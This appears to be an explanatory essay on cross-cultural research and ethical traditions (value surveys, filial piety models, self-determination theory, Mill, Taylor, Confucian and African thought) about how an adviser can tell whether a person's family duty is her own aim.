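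A group's ranking of its values is hard to interpret without a comparison. The American students ranked benevolence first, but their rating of it was only a little above the international norm. They differed much more on achievement, which they rated 1.7 standard deviations above the norm, and universalism, which they rated 1.7 below. They also rated self-direction 0.7 below the norm and conformity and tradition slightly above it, so an adviser who assumed that Americans want above all to go their own way would have misjudged the average student in this sample. The Singaporean teachers fit their stereotype better. They rated self-direction 1.5 standard deviations below the norm, and security, conformity and tradition about one above. The researchers collected both sets of data between 1989 and 1995, so students and teachers today may answer differently.

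The clearest exceptions were in Africa. Correlations with the worldwide pattern averaged .80 for African teachers and .73 for African students, and every black African sample rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low. So did the students in Fiji and the Philippines. Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest, but did not test, that large households, which averaged more than ten people in the African nations, depend on obedience to shared rules and leave children little privacy to develop a will of their own. They also found signs of less reliable answers in six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, and think this probably explains some of the poor fit. Vignoles and colleagues later found African samples that leaned towards self-interest. This is consistent with the earlier result, since someone can obey the household's rules and still care more about her own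 success than about getting on with everyone in it.

Like Tiberius's list of things that almost everyone values, the shared order doesn't settle the eldest child's dilemma, because both of her wishes reflect values that rank highly. Her wish to help her parents belongs under benevolence, and her wish to decide her own future belongs under self-direction. The questionnaire also has an item on honouring parents and elders, which Schwartz places under conformity, in the middle of the shared order.

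### Family happiness against personal happiness

In *Family First*, Krys, Yeung and colleagues (2023) directly compared how highly people value a person's own life satisfaction and the happiness of that person's family. They surveyed 12,819 people, mostly students, in 49 countries between 2017 and 2019. Participants judged how far "the ideal or perfect person" would agree with statements such as "You are satisfied with your life", and then with similar statements about the happiness of the person's family. The researchers subtracted one score from the other so that any tendency to agree with everything would largely cancel out.

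They did this with two measures of happiness. One was satisfaction with life, and the other was harmony with the people around one, which fits some East Asian ideas of happiness better. On both measures, family happiness was rated higher in 48 of the 49 countries, and in Ghana the two were practically equal. The difference was statistically reliable in about three-quarters of the countries.

The average difference was also small, with ideal family satisfaction at 6.94 and ideal personal satisfaction at 6.71. Individuals' difference scores had a standard deviation of 1.14, so many participants must have rated the two equally or rated personal satisfaction higher.

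The countries also did not line up as a contrast between individualism and collectivism would predict. On life satisfaction, the family's lead was 0.68 points in Taiwan, 0.44 in China, 0.36 in the United States and 0.32 in Canada, but only 0.13 in Saudi Arabia and 0.02 in Colombia. Krys and colleagues conclude that individualism does not explain the differences, though their own tables are slightly less clear-cut. Once they took national income into account, higher scores on Hofstede's individualism index went with a smaller lead for the family (correlations of −.44 and −.33 on the two measures). A newer individualism index showed no reliable relationship. The analysis included dozens of correlations, so a few would look meaningful by chance.

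The researchers found a more consistent link with *relational mobility*, how freely people in a society can form and leave relationships. Where leaving was harder, the family's happiness had a larger lead (correlations of about −.45). People who can't easily replace their families may have more reason to worry about an unhappy one. The researchers treat this finding with caution because they had mobility scores for only 22 of the 49 countries.

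The study is less useful for understanding the eldest child because it refers to an ideal person. She might think that a perfect daughter would care most about her family's happiness, but not intend to live that way herself. Krys and colleagues acknowledge that real desires may be more selfish than ideals. They also let participants decide who counted as family. One student may have thought of her parents, and another of a husband and children she hoped to have. For the second student, putting the family first might well mean moving abroad.

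### How much of the variation lies between countries?

In Krys and colleagues' data, about 2 per cent of the variation in answers was between countries, and the rest was between people within them. Two participants from the same country therefore differed nearly as much, on average, as two from different countries. The other 98 per cent includes measurement error as well as real differences between people.

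The question about making parents proud gives a very different result. About 29 per cent of the variation in answers lies between countries when the four answers are scored from 1 to 4, people who gave no opinion are left out and all nine samples count equally. The share falls to about 12 per cent when only whether people agreed is counted. More than half of the apparent difference between countries therefore depends on the word "strongly", the part of the answer most open to differences in how people use a scale. These nine places also differ unusually sharply, and a fuller set of countries might well give a lower share.

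Even 29 per cent leaves most of the variation within countries, so it is hard to guess one person's answer from her nationality.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analyzed three datasets that measure values in different ways: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries. Across about 169,000 people, they found more consensus than disagreement on value priorities, and they rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Values to do with autonomy, relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere. Conformity was the only type of value for which the data suggested that people within a culture share a view that differs from those of other cultures.

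They also say that their analysis rules out reference-group effects and answering habits as explanations for the results. This strengthens the case for broad agreement on abstract values, but the doubts about individual statements, such as the one on parental pride, remain.

Separating what people value from what they think those values require of them makes the two kinds of evidence easier to reconcile. Georgians and the Dutch could give similar ratings to helping the people close to them and still disagree almost completely about who should look after an elderly mother. An adviser who relies on the shared ranking will correctly assume that the eldest child cares about her parents but may misjudge what she believes she owes them, and that belief is more likely to decide whether she goes.

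### What people mention when nobody gives them a list

All of these surveys gave people a list of values to rate. *What Makes Life Meaningful?* (Silver, van Kessel and colleagues, 2021) instead analysed open answers that the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, collected from 18,850 adults in 17 advanced economies. Interviewers asked people what they found meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying in their lives, and coders sorted the answers into 20 topics.

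Family was the most common topic in 14 of the 17 places. The exceptions were Spain, where health came first; South Korea, where material well-being did; and Taiwan, where people most often mentioned their society, including its convenience, freedom and health care. Work was among the top three topics in most places, but 43 per cent of Italians mentioned it, compared with only 6 per cent of South Koreans. In the United States, about half or more of the respondents mentioned family, and around a third as many mentioned their careers. This is evidence against assuming by default that an American's career is her deeper aim.

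The United States was the only place surveyed where a sizeable group, 15 per cent, mentioned religion or God. No more than 5 per cent did so anywhere else. Among Americans, the share ranged from 13 per cent of mainline Protestants to 34 per cent of evangelicals. But all 17 places were fairly rich, and none was in Africa, South Asia or Latin America, so the survey can't show how rare such answers are worldwide. Krys and colleagues note that in each of more than 60 countries in the World Values Survey, people on average rated family as more important than religion, work, friends, leisure or politics, though these averages can hide many people who would put their faith first.

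The Pew Research Center warns against comparing its percentages too directly. In South Korea and Japan, at least half of respondents mentioned only one topic, compared with 34 per cent in the typical country. Naming fewer topics lowers the percentage for each one, so material well-being ranked first in South Korea with 19 per cent but second in Spain with 42 per cent. The share who gave no real answer ranged from 1 per cent in Spain to 23 per cent in the United States. American respondents also saw a longer version of the question in an online panel, while people elsewhere answered by telephone.

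The topics also overlap more than a ranking suggests. One respondent whose answer was counted under material well-being wanted "a decent income to support my family". Even a full answer to this question shows what gives someone satisfaction now but not what they would sacrifice for it.

### Are priorities changing?

Santos and colleagues reported in 2017 that individualism had risen in most of the countries they studied, in both practices and values. Practices include how many people live alone. A widow may live alone because her children have stopped caring about her, or because she can now afford to keep her own flat, so a rise in such practices doesn't always mean that what people care about most has changed.

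Greater wealth and individualism also don't necessarily make family a lower priority. Across the 49 countries that Krys and colleagues studied, national income had no reliable relationship with how much people prioritized family happiness over personal happiness. Participants with more highly educated parents gave family slightly more priority. These comparisons cover a single point in time, so they can't show what happens as a country grows richer, but they don't suggest that family is bound to lose importance.

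Differences between age groups are just as hard to interpret. In the 17 economies, people under 30 were often more likely than older people to mention friends, work, education and hobbies. This may reflect age rather than a change in the country, as with the Japanese students and older workers whom Matsumoto compared. Repeated surveys are better evidence of change, and they have found some even over short periods. The Pew Research Center reports that Americans, particularly Republicans, became more likely between 2017 and 2021 to name freedom and independence as a source of meaning.

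Kseniya Kizilova of the World Values Survey Association told Braunstein that people's values "don't change that quickly", which is why the survey can leave several years between waves. Beliefs about caring for parents may be less stable if they depend on who else can provide the care. Braunstein suggests that low birth rates and ageing populations may force European governments to cut the services that have made it easy to say that children owe their parents no such care. Danes and Finns might then answer more like Georgians, even if their feelings about their parents had not changed.

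## When is a family duty a person's own aim?

Surveys can show how many people accept a duty to care for their parents, but not why they accept it. Suppose two eldest children turn down the same job abroad. One stays because she wants to be with her mother while she still can, and the other because her father would stop speaking to her if she left. Both would agree on a survey that they have a duty to care for their parents, and both might tell a friend that they have to stay.

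An adviser who told the first woman that she was giving in to her family would be wrong about her. The second woman might agree with him, in which case his remark would be an internal critique. The adviser therefore needs a way to tell an endorsed duty from an imposed one.

He would still need to know how she ranks it, since a duty can be her own without being her deeper aim.

### Two kinds of filial piety

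Psychologists in Chinese societies came to this problem through a disagreement about whether filial piety is good for people. Bedford and Yeh (2019), in *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety*, describe the conflicting early results. David Ho, who developed one of the first measures, linked filial attitudes to harsh, controlling parents and to less independent, less creative children. Other researchers focused on family relationships and found that filial piety supported warmth and harmony.

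Yeh and Bedford's *dual filial piety model*, published in 2003, explains the conflict by separating two things that both sides had called filial piety. *Reciprocal* filial piety grows out of gratitude and affection built up over years of daily life with one's parents. *Authoritarian* filial piety comes from the child's role in a family hierarchy. It involves obeying parents because they are senior, suppressing wishes that conflict with theirs, and protecting the family's name. Both have roots in Confucian thought, though different periods of Chinese history emphasised one or the other.

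A person can have both reciprocal and authoritarian piety. In the model, someone high in both can consider her own choices alongside her obligations, and finds it fairly easy to combine her parents' needs with her own. Someone high only in reciprocal piety puts personal choice ahead of role obligations and experiences caring for her parents as love. Someone high only in authoritarian piety is obedient but less close to her parents, and tends to experience the same care as self-sacrifice. Someone low in both stays distant from her parents.

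Authoritarian piety, like reciprocal piety, can be a person's own aim. Bedford and Yeh say that it meets a need to belong and can reflect obligations a person has internalised. A woman who defers to her father because she believes daughters should is acting on her own belief, even if her adviser dislikes it.

Yeh and Bedford's questionnaire also can't fully separate the two motives. One of its authoritarian items is about giving up one's aspirations to meet one's parents' expectations. The eldest child might agree with it because she fears her parents or because she adores them.

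### What each kind predicts

According to Bedford and Yeh, people higher in reciprocal piety tend to be more satisfied with their lives, more empathetic and better at talking about themselves. People higher in authoritarian piety tend to report more stress, anxiety and depression. *Adolescents' Filial Piety Attitudes in Relation to Their Perceived Parenting Styles*, which compares urban and rural China, cites earlier research that also linked reciprocal piety to better school results.

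Reciprocal and authoritarian filial piety are both associated with less conflict between parents and adolescents. Reciprocal piety, which generally has the stronger effect, helps them make up after a disagreement, while authoritarian piety leads the child to hold back. So an adviser who hears that the eldest child never argues with her parents can't tell whether she agrees with them.

The difference also appears among adults who look after their parents. Bedford and Yeh cite a study of end-of-life care in which children with more reciprocal piety felt less burdened, and their parents had a greater sense of self-worth. Authoritarian piety brought neither benefit. *Filial piety and older adult caregiving among Chinese and Chinese-American families* describes authoritarian piety as a risk to carers' mental health and reciprocal piety as protective.

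Most of these findings are correlations, and they have obvious alternative explanations. A child with kind parents has more to be grateful for and would probably be happier anyway. Authoritarian piety is also more common among people with less money and schooling, and reciprocal piety among people with more, so poverty may cause some of the extra stress.

In the mid-1980s China introduced the Family Support Agreement, a voluntary contract in which adult children promise to provide for their parents. The authorities can prosecute those who break it. Bedford and Yeh report a study that found the agreements made care less spontaneous and less affectionate, and led to more lawsuits within families. Families that were already quarrelling may have been more likely to want a contract, but the legal requirement may also make a son who used to visit because he missed his mother enjoy the visits less.

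### Obligation among American teenagers

Andrew Fuligni, Vivian Tseng and May Lam studied family obligation in the United States, which encourages teenagers to become independent. In 1999 they reported on more than 800 students in the tenth and twelfth grades, from families with Chinese, Filipino, Mexican, Central or South American, or European backgrounds. The students rated how much they should help at home, respect their family's wishes and support their relatives in the future.

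Students with Asian and Latin American backgrounds felt all of these obligations more strongly than those with European backgrounds. The differences tended to be large, and they remained after the researchers accounted for income, family composition and how long the family had been in the country. A stronger sense of obligation generally went with better relationships and more motivation at school. But the students who felt it most strongly had grades as low as, or lower than, those of students who felt it least. They may have had less time for homework, or students who were doing badly may have put more effort into the family.

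Eva Telzer and Fuligni then asked several hundred adolescents with Mexican, Chinese and European backgrounds to keep a short diary every day for two weeks, recording their mood and whether they had helped their families. *Providing Support Differentially Affects Asian American and Latinx Psychosocial and Physiological Well-Being* summarises the study as finding that the adolescents were happier on days when they helped. Much of the increase came from feeling that they were fulfilling their role in the family.

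Unlike a single questionnaire, the diary compares each teenager with herself on other days. Cheerful people may be more helpful in general, but that can't explain why the same girl is happier on days when she helps. She might still help on those days because she is already in a good mood.

The role-fulfilment finding also complicates the contrast between affection and role, because these teenagers enjoyed being a good son or daughter. Acting from a role need not feel like giving in to pressure. But they mostly did everyday tasks, such as cooking or minding a brother. A girl can enjoy cooking dinner for her family and still not want to give up a job abroad for them.

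### When a mother chooses

*Rethinking the Value of Choice* (Iyengar and Lepper, 1999) tested whether Asian American and Anglo American children lose interest in a task when their mother picks it, as we would expect if people resent decisions that others make for them.

In the first experiment, about a hundred children aged seven to nine were asked to solve anagrams on one of six topics, such as animals or food. The experimenter let some children choose the topic, chose it herself for others, and told the rest that their mothers had chosen it. Each child then had a few minutes of free time, and the researchers timed how long they kept working on the anagrams. Psychologists often treat this as a sign of *intrinsic motivation*, doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself.

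The Anglo American children went on longest when they had chosen the topic themselves. They lost interest about equally whether the experimenter or their mother had chosen it. The Asian American children went on longest when they believed their mother had chosen. They were least interested when the experimenter had, so they weren't simply happy to obey any adult.

In the second experiment, older children practised maths with a computer game. Some made trivial choices about the game themselves, such as what to call a spaceship. Others were told that their classmates, or pupils at another school, had voted on these choices. Anglo American children again did best with their own choices, while Asian American children did best with their classmates' choices.

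These results suggest that a person can adopt the choice of someone she trusts as her own. In 2008, Bao and Lam found support for this in four small experiments with fifth-graders in Hong Kong. Children who felt close to the mother or teacher who chose for them were about as motivated as when they chose for themselves. Children who did not feel close to her were more motivated by their own choices. These findings somewhat change the lesson of the original experiments, because they make the relationship more important than the child's ethnic background.

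Bao and Lam tested the same idea without repeating the exact procedure, and the original design still seems to lack a large preregistered replication, in which researchers fix their analysis before collecting data. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. The findings on anagrams also may not apply to larger choices, such as a career, because none of the children had to give up anything they badly wanted. An eldest child who would happily let her mother choose a puzzle might be miserable if her mother chose where she lived.

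### Helping because others expect it

As far as the Asian American children knew, their mothers had expressed a wish. In adult life, a wish like this often becomes an expectation, and people may disapprove of anyone who ignores it. In *Culture and the role of choice in agency*, Miller, Das and Chakravarthy (2011) studied how adults in India and the United States see help that others expect them to give.

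One of the three studies compared cases in which people strongly expect someone to help a friend with cases in which they expect it only weakly. Respondents judged how satisfying and how freely chosen helping would be in each case. Another study compared helping family members with helping strangers, and the third used a questionnaire about motivation.

Miller and colleagues found that Americans associated strongly expected help with less satisfaction and less choice than weakly expected help, while Indians associated the two with equal satisfaction and equal choice. Stronger expectations to help family and friends correlated with more satisfaction and more choice among Indians, but not among Americans.

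Suppose an eldest daughter tells an American adviser, "Everyone expects me to stay." The adviser may hear a complaint about pressure. If the daughter is from India, she may only be describing her situation, and may feel that she is staying by choice. An American daughter could mean the same, and the adviser can't tell from cultural averages what either one means.

*A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, a later review of the research programme, describes the same contrast. Americans in these studies found more satisfaction in acting autonomously than in meeting social expectations, whereas Indians found a lot in both. The pattern recurs across the programme's own studies, but this is weaker evidence than a replication by an independent team. The comparisons also rely on what people say about helping, and Indian respondents may have said they enjoyed helping their families because they thought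 a good person should.

*What counts as a choice?* (2010) reports that Americans are more likely than Indians to see actions as choices. Indians were more likely to see an action as a choice when it was a response to another person than when it wasn't. An adviser who asks the eldest child whether she "chose" to stay may therefore learn more about how she uses the word than about whether anyone forced her.

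### Autonomy is not independence

The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which offers a way to describe someone who willingly does what others expect. It distinguishes *autonomy*, acting for reasons one endorses, from *independence*, managing without relying on others. In *Culture, Personal Autonomy and Individualism* (2008), the psychologist Valery Chirkov argues that researchers often confuse autonomy with independence and individualism, and so conclude that autonomy matters only in the West.

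Researchers who use the theory ask people to rate four kinds of reason for doing something, which range from the least autonomous to the most. The examples below apply these to the eldest child.

| Kind of reason | For staying with her parents | For taking the job abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| External: to gain a reward or avoid punishment | Her father will stop speaking to her if she goes | Her father will stop supporting her if she stays |
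| Introjected: to win approval or avoid guilt | She would feel like a bad daughter if she left | She would feel like a failure beside her classmates if she stayed |
| Identified: because it is important to her | Her parents' care matters to her | The work matters to her |
| Integrated: because she has thought it through and fully chosen it | She has weighed what she would lose and still wants to stay | She has weighed what she would lose and still wants to go |

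She can stay autonomously or leave under pressure.

Chirkov, Ryan, Kim and Kaplan (2003), in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence*, used this method with 559 students: 111 in South Korea, 159 in Russia, 94 in Turkey and 195 in the United States. The students rated their reasons for 24 practices. Some were individualist, such as cultivating an identity independent of others and competing at work, and some were collectivist, such as keeping harmony in one's groups and sacrificing self-interest for a group.

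In all four countries, people with more autonomous reasons for these practices tended to have higher wellbeing. This supports the idea that people can follow collectivist practices autonomously, and that doing so matters to their wellbeing. But the study measured everything at one time, so people who were already content may have been more willing to endorse what they did.

Students also endorsed "horizontal" practices, which treat people as equals, more fully than "vertical" ones, which involve rank or competition. Vertical practices included both sacrificing oneself for the group and striving to compete at work, so an adviser who suspects that a duty to parents comes from outside the person should be equally suspicious of ambition.

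The Turkish psychologist Çiğdem Kağıtçıbaşı made a similar point in different terms. She separated two questions that theories of the self often merge: whether a person governs her own actions or lets others govern them, and how close she is to other people. Someone can govern her own actions and also be close to others, a combination Kağıtçıbaşı called the *autonomous-related self*. She thought this kind of self would become more common as families grew richer. Parents who need their children's earnings have reason to discourage them from going their own way, but parents with pensions can allow it and still want their children near.

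Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2013) applied the distinction to decisions at home in *Autonomy in Family Decision Making for Chinese Adolescents*. They treated whether an adolescent decides alone as separate from whether she endorses the way the family decides. A girl may leave a decision to her parents because she trusts their judgement or because she is tired of arguing, and she may decide alone because she wants to or because nobody at home will help her.

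### Do the questionnaires favour Western answers?

Some cultural psychologists, including Markus, Kitayama and Miller, doubt that a theory built around autonomy can be neutral between cultures, because they regard ideas about agency as products of a culture. If they are right, the scale may measure how closely someone's account of her reasons resembles one that American psychologists find healthy.

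For example, the scale counts avoiding guilt as a fairly controlled reason for acting. If the eldest child's guilt about leaving comes from her commitment to her parents, the scale will count that commitment as evidence of pressure.

The most autonomous kind of reason may have a similar bias, because it requires careful thought and a full choice. *Family Assistance Experiences of Adolescents in Marriage Immigrant Families* describes interviews with ten Korean-born adolescents who saw helping at home as natural, right and part of growing up. Someone who has never considered refusing might not say that she had thoughtfully chosen to help, but that wouldn't mean somebody had made her do it.

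Researchers usually combine the four ratings into one score, which creates a further difficulty. In a common version, they double the integrated rating, add the identified one, then subtract the introjected rating and twice the external one. If the eldest child rates all four reasons at 5 out of 5, her score is 10 + 5 − 5 − 10, which is zero. A person who rates them all at 1 also scores zero, despite having hardly any reason to act. The eldest child, however, is under heavy pressure to do something she deeply believes in, much like the people in Bedford and Yeh's model who are high in both kinds of piety.

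Chirkov replies that culture shapes how people value autonomy and what they call it, but that the experience of acting willingly, and its benefits, are the same everywhere. He cites studies of students' motivation in China, Japan, Russia, Germany and Belgium, in which translated questionnaires worked much as they had in North America. In these countries too, more autonomous students learned better and felt better.

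This is a reasonable answer to the charge that autonomy matters only to Westerners. The Indian findings even support it, because respondents who accepted strong expectations still reported a sense of choice, and Miller and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that choice matters in collectivist cultures. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about guilt, because a scale can produce the same correlations in several countries and still misclassify some people in all of them.

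Chirkov also argues that some cultural practices suit human nature less well than others, and so are worse for people. He may be right, but he accepts that psychologists need more research to decide between his view and the view that people do best when they fit their culture's values. If an adviser tells the eldest child that her family's customs thwart a basic human need, the critique is external unless the child already judges her life by such needs.

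### What a listener could notice

These studies used questionnaires, diaries and puzzles, so they did not test whether a friend can tell from conversation whether someone endorses a family duty. They do suggest which signs a friend could listen for and which are unreliable.

One useful clue is who the eldest child talks about when she explains herself. If she says that her mother gets confused in the evenings and calms down when they cook together, her reason concerns her mother. If she mostly talks about what the aunts will say, she may be trying to avoid punishment or disapproval. But she may also care about the family's good name for its own sake, so the adviser would have to ask why the aunts' opinion matters to her.

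He could then ask her to imagine the pressure was gone: "If your parents told you to go, and meant it, would you still want to stay?" A yes suggests that the duty is her own aim. A no is harder to interpret. She may have been staying out of fear, or because her parents wanted her there, a reason she fully endorsed until they changed their minds. Asking whether she would be relieved or disappointed may help to separate these, though someone can feel both.

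How she carries out the duty may also help show whether it is her own aim. Bedford and Yeh associate reciprocal piety with voluntary support and with knowing one's parents as individuals. A daughter who rearranges her week because her father has taken up chess is probably doing more than the minimum her relatives demand. One who does only what they demand may be acting under pressure, or she may be exhausted or busy with three children of her own.

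The adviser should be careful with phrases like "I have to" and "it's my duty", because people use them for commitments they are proud of as well as for ones they resent. He also shouldn't put much weight on her asking her parents before deciding, since people can endorse a decision they did not make alone. Her tiredness is also weak evidence, because looking after someone is tiring even for a person who wants to do it. Whether the duty is harming her is a separate question, since she could endorse a duty that harms her.

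Her answers will also depend on who is listening. If her father is in the next room, she may describe the duty as her own aim to avoid trouble. With a colleague who admires people for leaving home, she may exaggerate the pressure because "my parents won't let me" sounds more respectable than "I would rather stay". The adviser will learn more if she can give either answer without having to defend it.

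He should ask the same questions about the job. Would she still want it if nobody at home ever heard about the salary, or if none of her classmates had gone abroad? If she hesitates over the job but not over her duty to her parents, then the job is the aim he should have been suspicious of.

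## Do ethical traditions rank self-fulfilment above duty?

An adviser who tells the eldest child what she "really" cares about may be relying on a theory of what people are. If he thinks everyone has a true self underneath their upbringing, he will tend to see the job as her deeper aim and the duty as something her family put there. An adviser who thinks people become who they are through their families may instead see the duty as her deeper aim.

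Philosophers and religious writers have defended putting self-fulfilment above duty, putting duty first, and several other views. The four traditions below are modern Western thought about authenticity, Confucianism, African communitarianism and Hindu thought about dharma. None of them has a single agreed ranking of self-fulfilment and duty, and people within each have found grounds to challenge a duty without leaving the tradition. Their texts are also poor evidence of what anyone believes today, whether an adviser is using a Confucian classic to understand a woman in Seoul or a Victorian essay to understand a woman in Leeds.

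### Choosing a plan of life

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the Victorian essay most often quoted in favour of self-fulfilment, argues that individuality is part of wellbeing, and that people should be free to live in their own way where their conduct mainly concerns themselves. Mill complained that his contemporaries asked what people of their position usually did instead of what they themselves preferred, until it no longer occurred to them to want anything except what was customary. He would not be fully satisfied if the eldest child sincerely said that she wanted to stay, because custom might have produced the wish.

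Mill regarded custom as evidence of what earlier people had learned, which gives it some claim to deference. But their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it. A custom may also suit ordinary circumstances and characters but not a particular person's. Even if the custom is good and suits her, she exercises no judgement by following it merely because it is the custom, and Mill thought judgement, like a muscle, weakens without use.

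The first two objections concern whether staying is a good idea. The third concerns only how she decides, so she could answer it by thinking hard about the job and then turning it down. Mill wrote that acting against one's own inclinations dulls the character, but he excluded cases that involve affection or the rights of others. He thought that holding back for other people's sake develops the feelings that make someone care about the good of others. Because of this exception, which is easy to miss, an adviser can't simply cite him as an authority for leaving one's parents.

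His ideal still favours people who choose their commitments. The Korean-born adolescents who saw helping at home as a natural part of growing up had not chosen it in his sense. He would consider that a loss to them, but they might disagree.

More than a century later, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor took up the same ideal in *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991). He describes a widespread "individualism of self-fulfilment", according to which people should live by their own sense of what matters and nobody else should dictate it. He thinks this outlook has led many people to lose sight of anything beyond themselves. He also rejects the relativism that often comes with it, the belief that nobody can argue about another person's values. But he defends the ideal of being true to oneself and bases most of his criticism on it.

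Taylor argues that nobody develops a self alone. People need languages to understand themselves, including those of art, gesture and love, and they learn these from others who matter to them. They go on defining themselves in dialogue with these people, and sometimes in a struggle against them. Taylor thinks a person's conversation with her parents can continue in her mind after they die. If he is right, moving abroad won't give the eldest child a self free of her parents' influence, though it may make it easier for her to disagree with them.

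He also argues that choosing something can't make it important. Nobody can make wiggling her toes in warm mud the most significant thing in her life just by deciding that it is. She would have to explain what it meant, using standards she did not invent. So if the eldest child says only that leaving is "my choice", an adviser can fairly ask what makes the job worth choosing. If she says only that about staying, he should ask what makes staying worth choosing.

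Taylor then distinguishes how people hold an aim from what the aim is. Authenticity requires that the aim be the person's own, but the aim may concern God, a political cause or the needs of other people. Staying with her parents could therefore be as authentic for the eldest child as leaving them.

### Is there a self beneath the roles?

The American philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont think even Taylor concedes too much to individualism. *On Confucian Role Ethics*, a post on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way, quotes their view of human beings as "relational persons constituted by the roles they live". On this view, the eldest child is a daughter, a sister, a friend and a colleague, and without any such roles, there would be no self left to have preferences.

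Ames (2010), in *Achieving Personal Identity in Confucian Role Ethics*, writes that Greek philosophers asked what a human being is, and often answered that it is a ready-made soul, while Confucians asked how someone becomes fully human. Rosemont and Ames (2016), in *Confucian Role Ethics*, add that a role already contains a standard, because one can be a good or bad teacher or spouse. They also argue that people can be unique without a self above their roles, because no two people have the same set of relationships.

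If Rosemont and Ames are right, "What do you want, apart from your family?" is a badly formed question. It doesn't follow that the eldest child should stay. They think that people who sacrifice themselves completely for others end up giving them very little, and that one person's welfare depends on another's. Her parents might gain little from a daughter who stayed and became bitter. She may also have a younger brother whose fees the new salary would pay. On their view she should be a good daughter and a good sister, but she still has to decide what to do when she can't fully be both.

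Other scholars doubt that role ethics leaves enough room for criticism. In Warp, Weft, and Way's *Role Ethics and Criticism*, the same blogger points out that the *Analects*, a collection of sayings by Confucius and his students, calls for judgements about how particular people carry out their roles. This would be hard under a very simple role ethics that told everyone to behave like others in the same role. If every daughter in town gave up work to nurse her parents, the eldest child could not ask whether the town expected too much of daughters. Rosemont and Ames can reply that a role has a standard beyond what most people do, but they then have to explain where that standard comes from.

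The *Analects* also contains passages that seem to describe a reflective self. Confucius says that an army can be robbed of its commander, but even a common man can't be robbed of his will. His student Zengzi examines himself every day. The philosopher Kwong-loi Shun argues that early Confucians thought people could reflect on their lives and set their own direction, whatever the influences around them. The evidence isn't decisive, because Zengzi reflects on how well he has lived his roles, asking whether he has done his best for others, been trustworthy with friends and practised what he was taught.

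Rosemont and Ames say they found no passage in the *Analects* that describes people in terms of freedom or autonomy. This is relevant evidence, though a text can describe someone holding to her own judgement without having a word for autonomy. They also argue for their reading on the grounds that individualism stands in the way of social justice, and that Confucius would have little to offer the modern world if he were an individualist. These reasons explain why they would welcome their reading, but don't show that Confucius held the view. *An Alternative to Individualism* proposes treating role ethics mainly as a philosophical argument about what people are, and less as an interpretation of early texts. An adviser who took this suggestion would not present role ethics to a Chinese client as what people in her culture believe.

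### When a good child has to object

The eldest child can accept every duty in the Confucian classics and still disagree with her parents. Those duties include *remonstrating*, or objecting respectfully when a parent is going wrong.

In *Analects* 4.18, Confucius says that children may gently raise objections with their parents. If the parents don't listen, the children should remain respectful and bear the hardship without resentment. Translators disagree about what else the passage forbids at this point. Some think it tells children not to disobey, while James Legge, a nineteenth-century translator, thought it tells them not to abandon their purpose. On Legge's reading, children can politely raise the matter again, whereas on the other reading they should give way.

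Chapter 15 of the *Classic of Filial Piety* more firmly requires a son to object when his father is about to do wrong. Zengzi asks whether a son who obeys his father's orders can be called filial, and Confucius, appalled by the question, answers that mere obedience is not filial. In ancient times, he says, a ruler with seven ministers willing to argue with him kept his realm even if he ruled badly. A feudal lord needed five such ministers and the head of a great house three. Likewise, a father with a son who will argue with him will not fall into wrongdoing.

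The reasoning is that filial children want what is good for their parents, and it is bad for parents to do wrong. Children who silently carry out a wrongful order therefore fail their parents by helping them do wrong. This argument criticises obedience by appealing to the same commitment that seemed to require it. Yeh and Bedford count obedience as part of authoritarian filial piety in their questionnaire, but in this chapter obeying can be unfilial.

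Remonstrance is a limited defence of the eldest child's own wishes, because it is a response to a parent's wrongdoing, and parents who would merely like her to stay are not doing wrong. The *Book of Rites*, another Confucian classic, puts her in a weaker position than a minister, who leaves a ruler after he ignores three objections. A child whose parents ignore three follows them in tears. In a chapter of the *Xunzi*, named after a philosopher of the third century BCE, children have more freedom and should disobey if obeying would endanger or disgrace their parents or require the children to behave like beasts.

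Suppose her father is too proud to pay a carer, so her mother lifts him out of bed every morning and is damaging her back. The eldest child could object to this as a filial daughter, without mentioning her career. If he agreed to pay a carer, her reasons for staying would change too. The next saying in the *Analects*, 4.19, is about her situation: while their parents are alive, children should not travel far, and if they do, they should have a definite destination. An adviser who quoted only the first half would be telling her to stay, but one who took the whole saying seriously might ask whether her parents could reach her and who would come if one of them fell ill.

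### Does the community make the person?

In "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought" (1984), the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that in African thought a person is defined by the community, whereas Western philosophers look for a feature of the individual, such as reason or memory. In his account, people become persons by carrying out the obligations of their place in the community, and they can fail to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* gives an example of this use of the word. Kenneth Kaunda, the former president of Zambia, praised Margaret Thatcher's achievements by calling her "truly a person".

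In *Person and community in African thought* (2002, first published in 1992), the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye argues that Menkiti exaggerated. Menkiti took the English use of "it" for babies as a sign that they are not yet persons. Gyekye replies that Akan, a language of Ghana, uses the same pronoun for babies and adults, so by the same argument adults would not be persons either. Menkiti also noted that African communities mourn old people with more ceremony than children. According to Gyekye, an elaborate funeral reflects what someone did in life, and many old people have simple ones. He adds that parents hold back their grief for a child because of beliefs about what grief might cause, such as the mother's infertility.

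Gyekye argues that people can fail to gain social status, but they are already persons because they can reason, choose and act morally. The community develops these capacities but does not create them, so it only partly makes someone a person. People can also examine its values and affirm, amend or reject them. He calls this position moderate communitarianism.

Menkiti and Gyekye may be talking partly about different things. Molefe (2017), in *Personhood and Rights in an African Tradition*, finds three meanings of "person" in Menkiti's essay: someone with an identity formed through relationships, someone to whom others owe respect, and someone who has become morally admirable. He thinks Menkiti was mainly interested in the third, while Gyekye's solution depends on capacities that everyone has from the start. That removes some of the conflict, since a newborn can deserve full respect without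 yet being morally admirable.

Molefe argues that personhood in Menkiti's sense involves duties only towards others. Gyekye also gives duties priority over rights. His example is looking after aged parents, which people do as a duty without first asking whether their parents have a right to it. But he insists that people have duties to themselves too. In his view, they should develop their abilities and carry out their own plans, and concern for others does not require them to devote their whole lives to other people.

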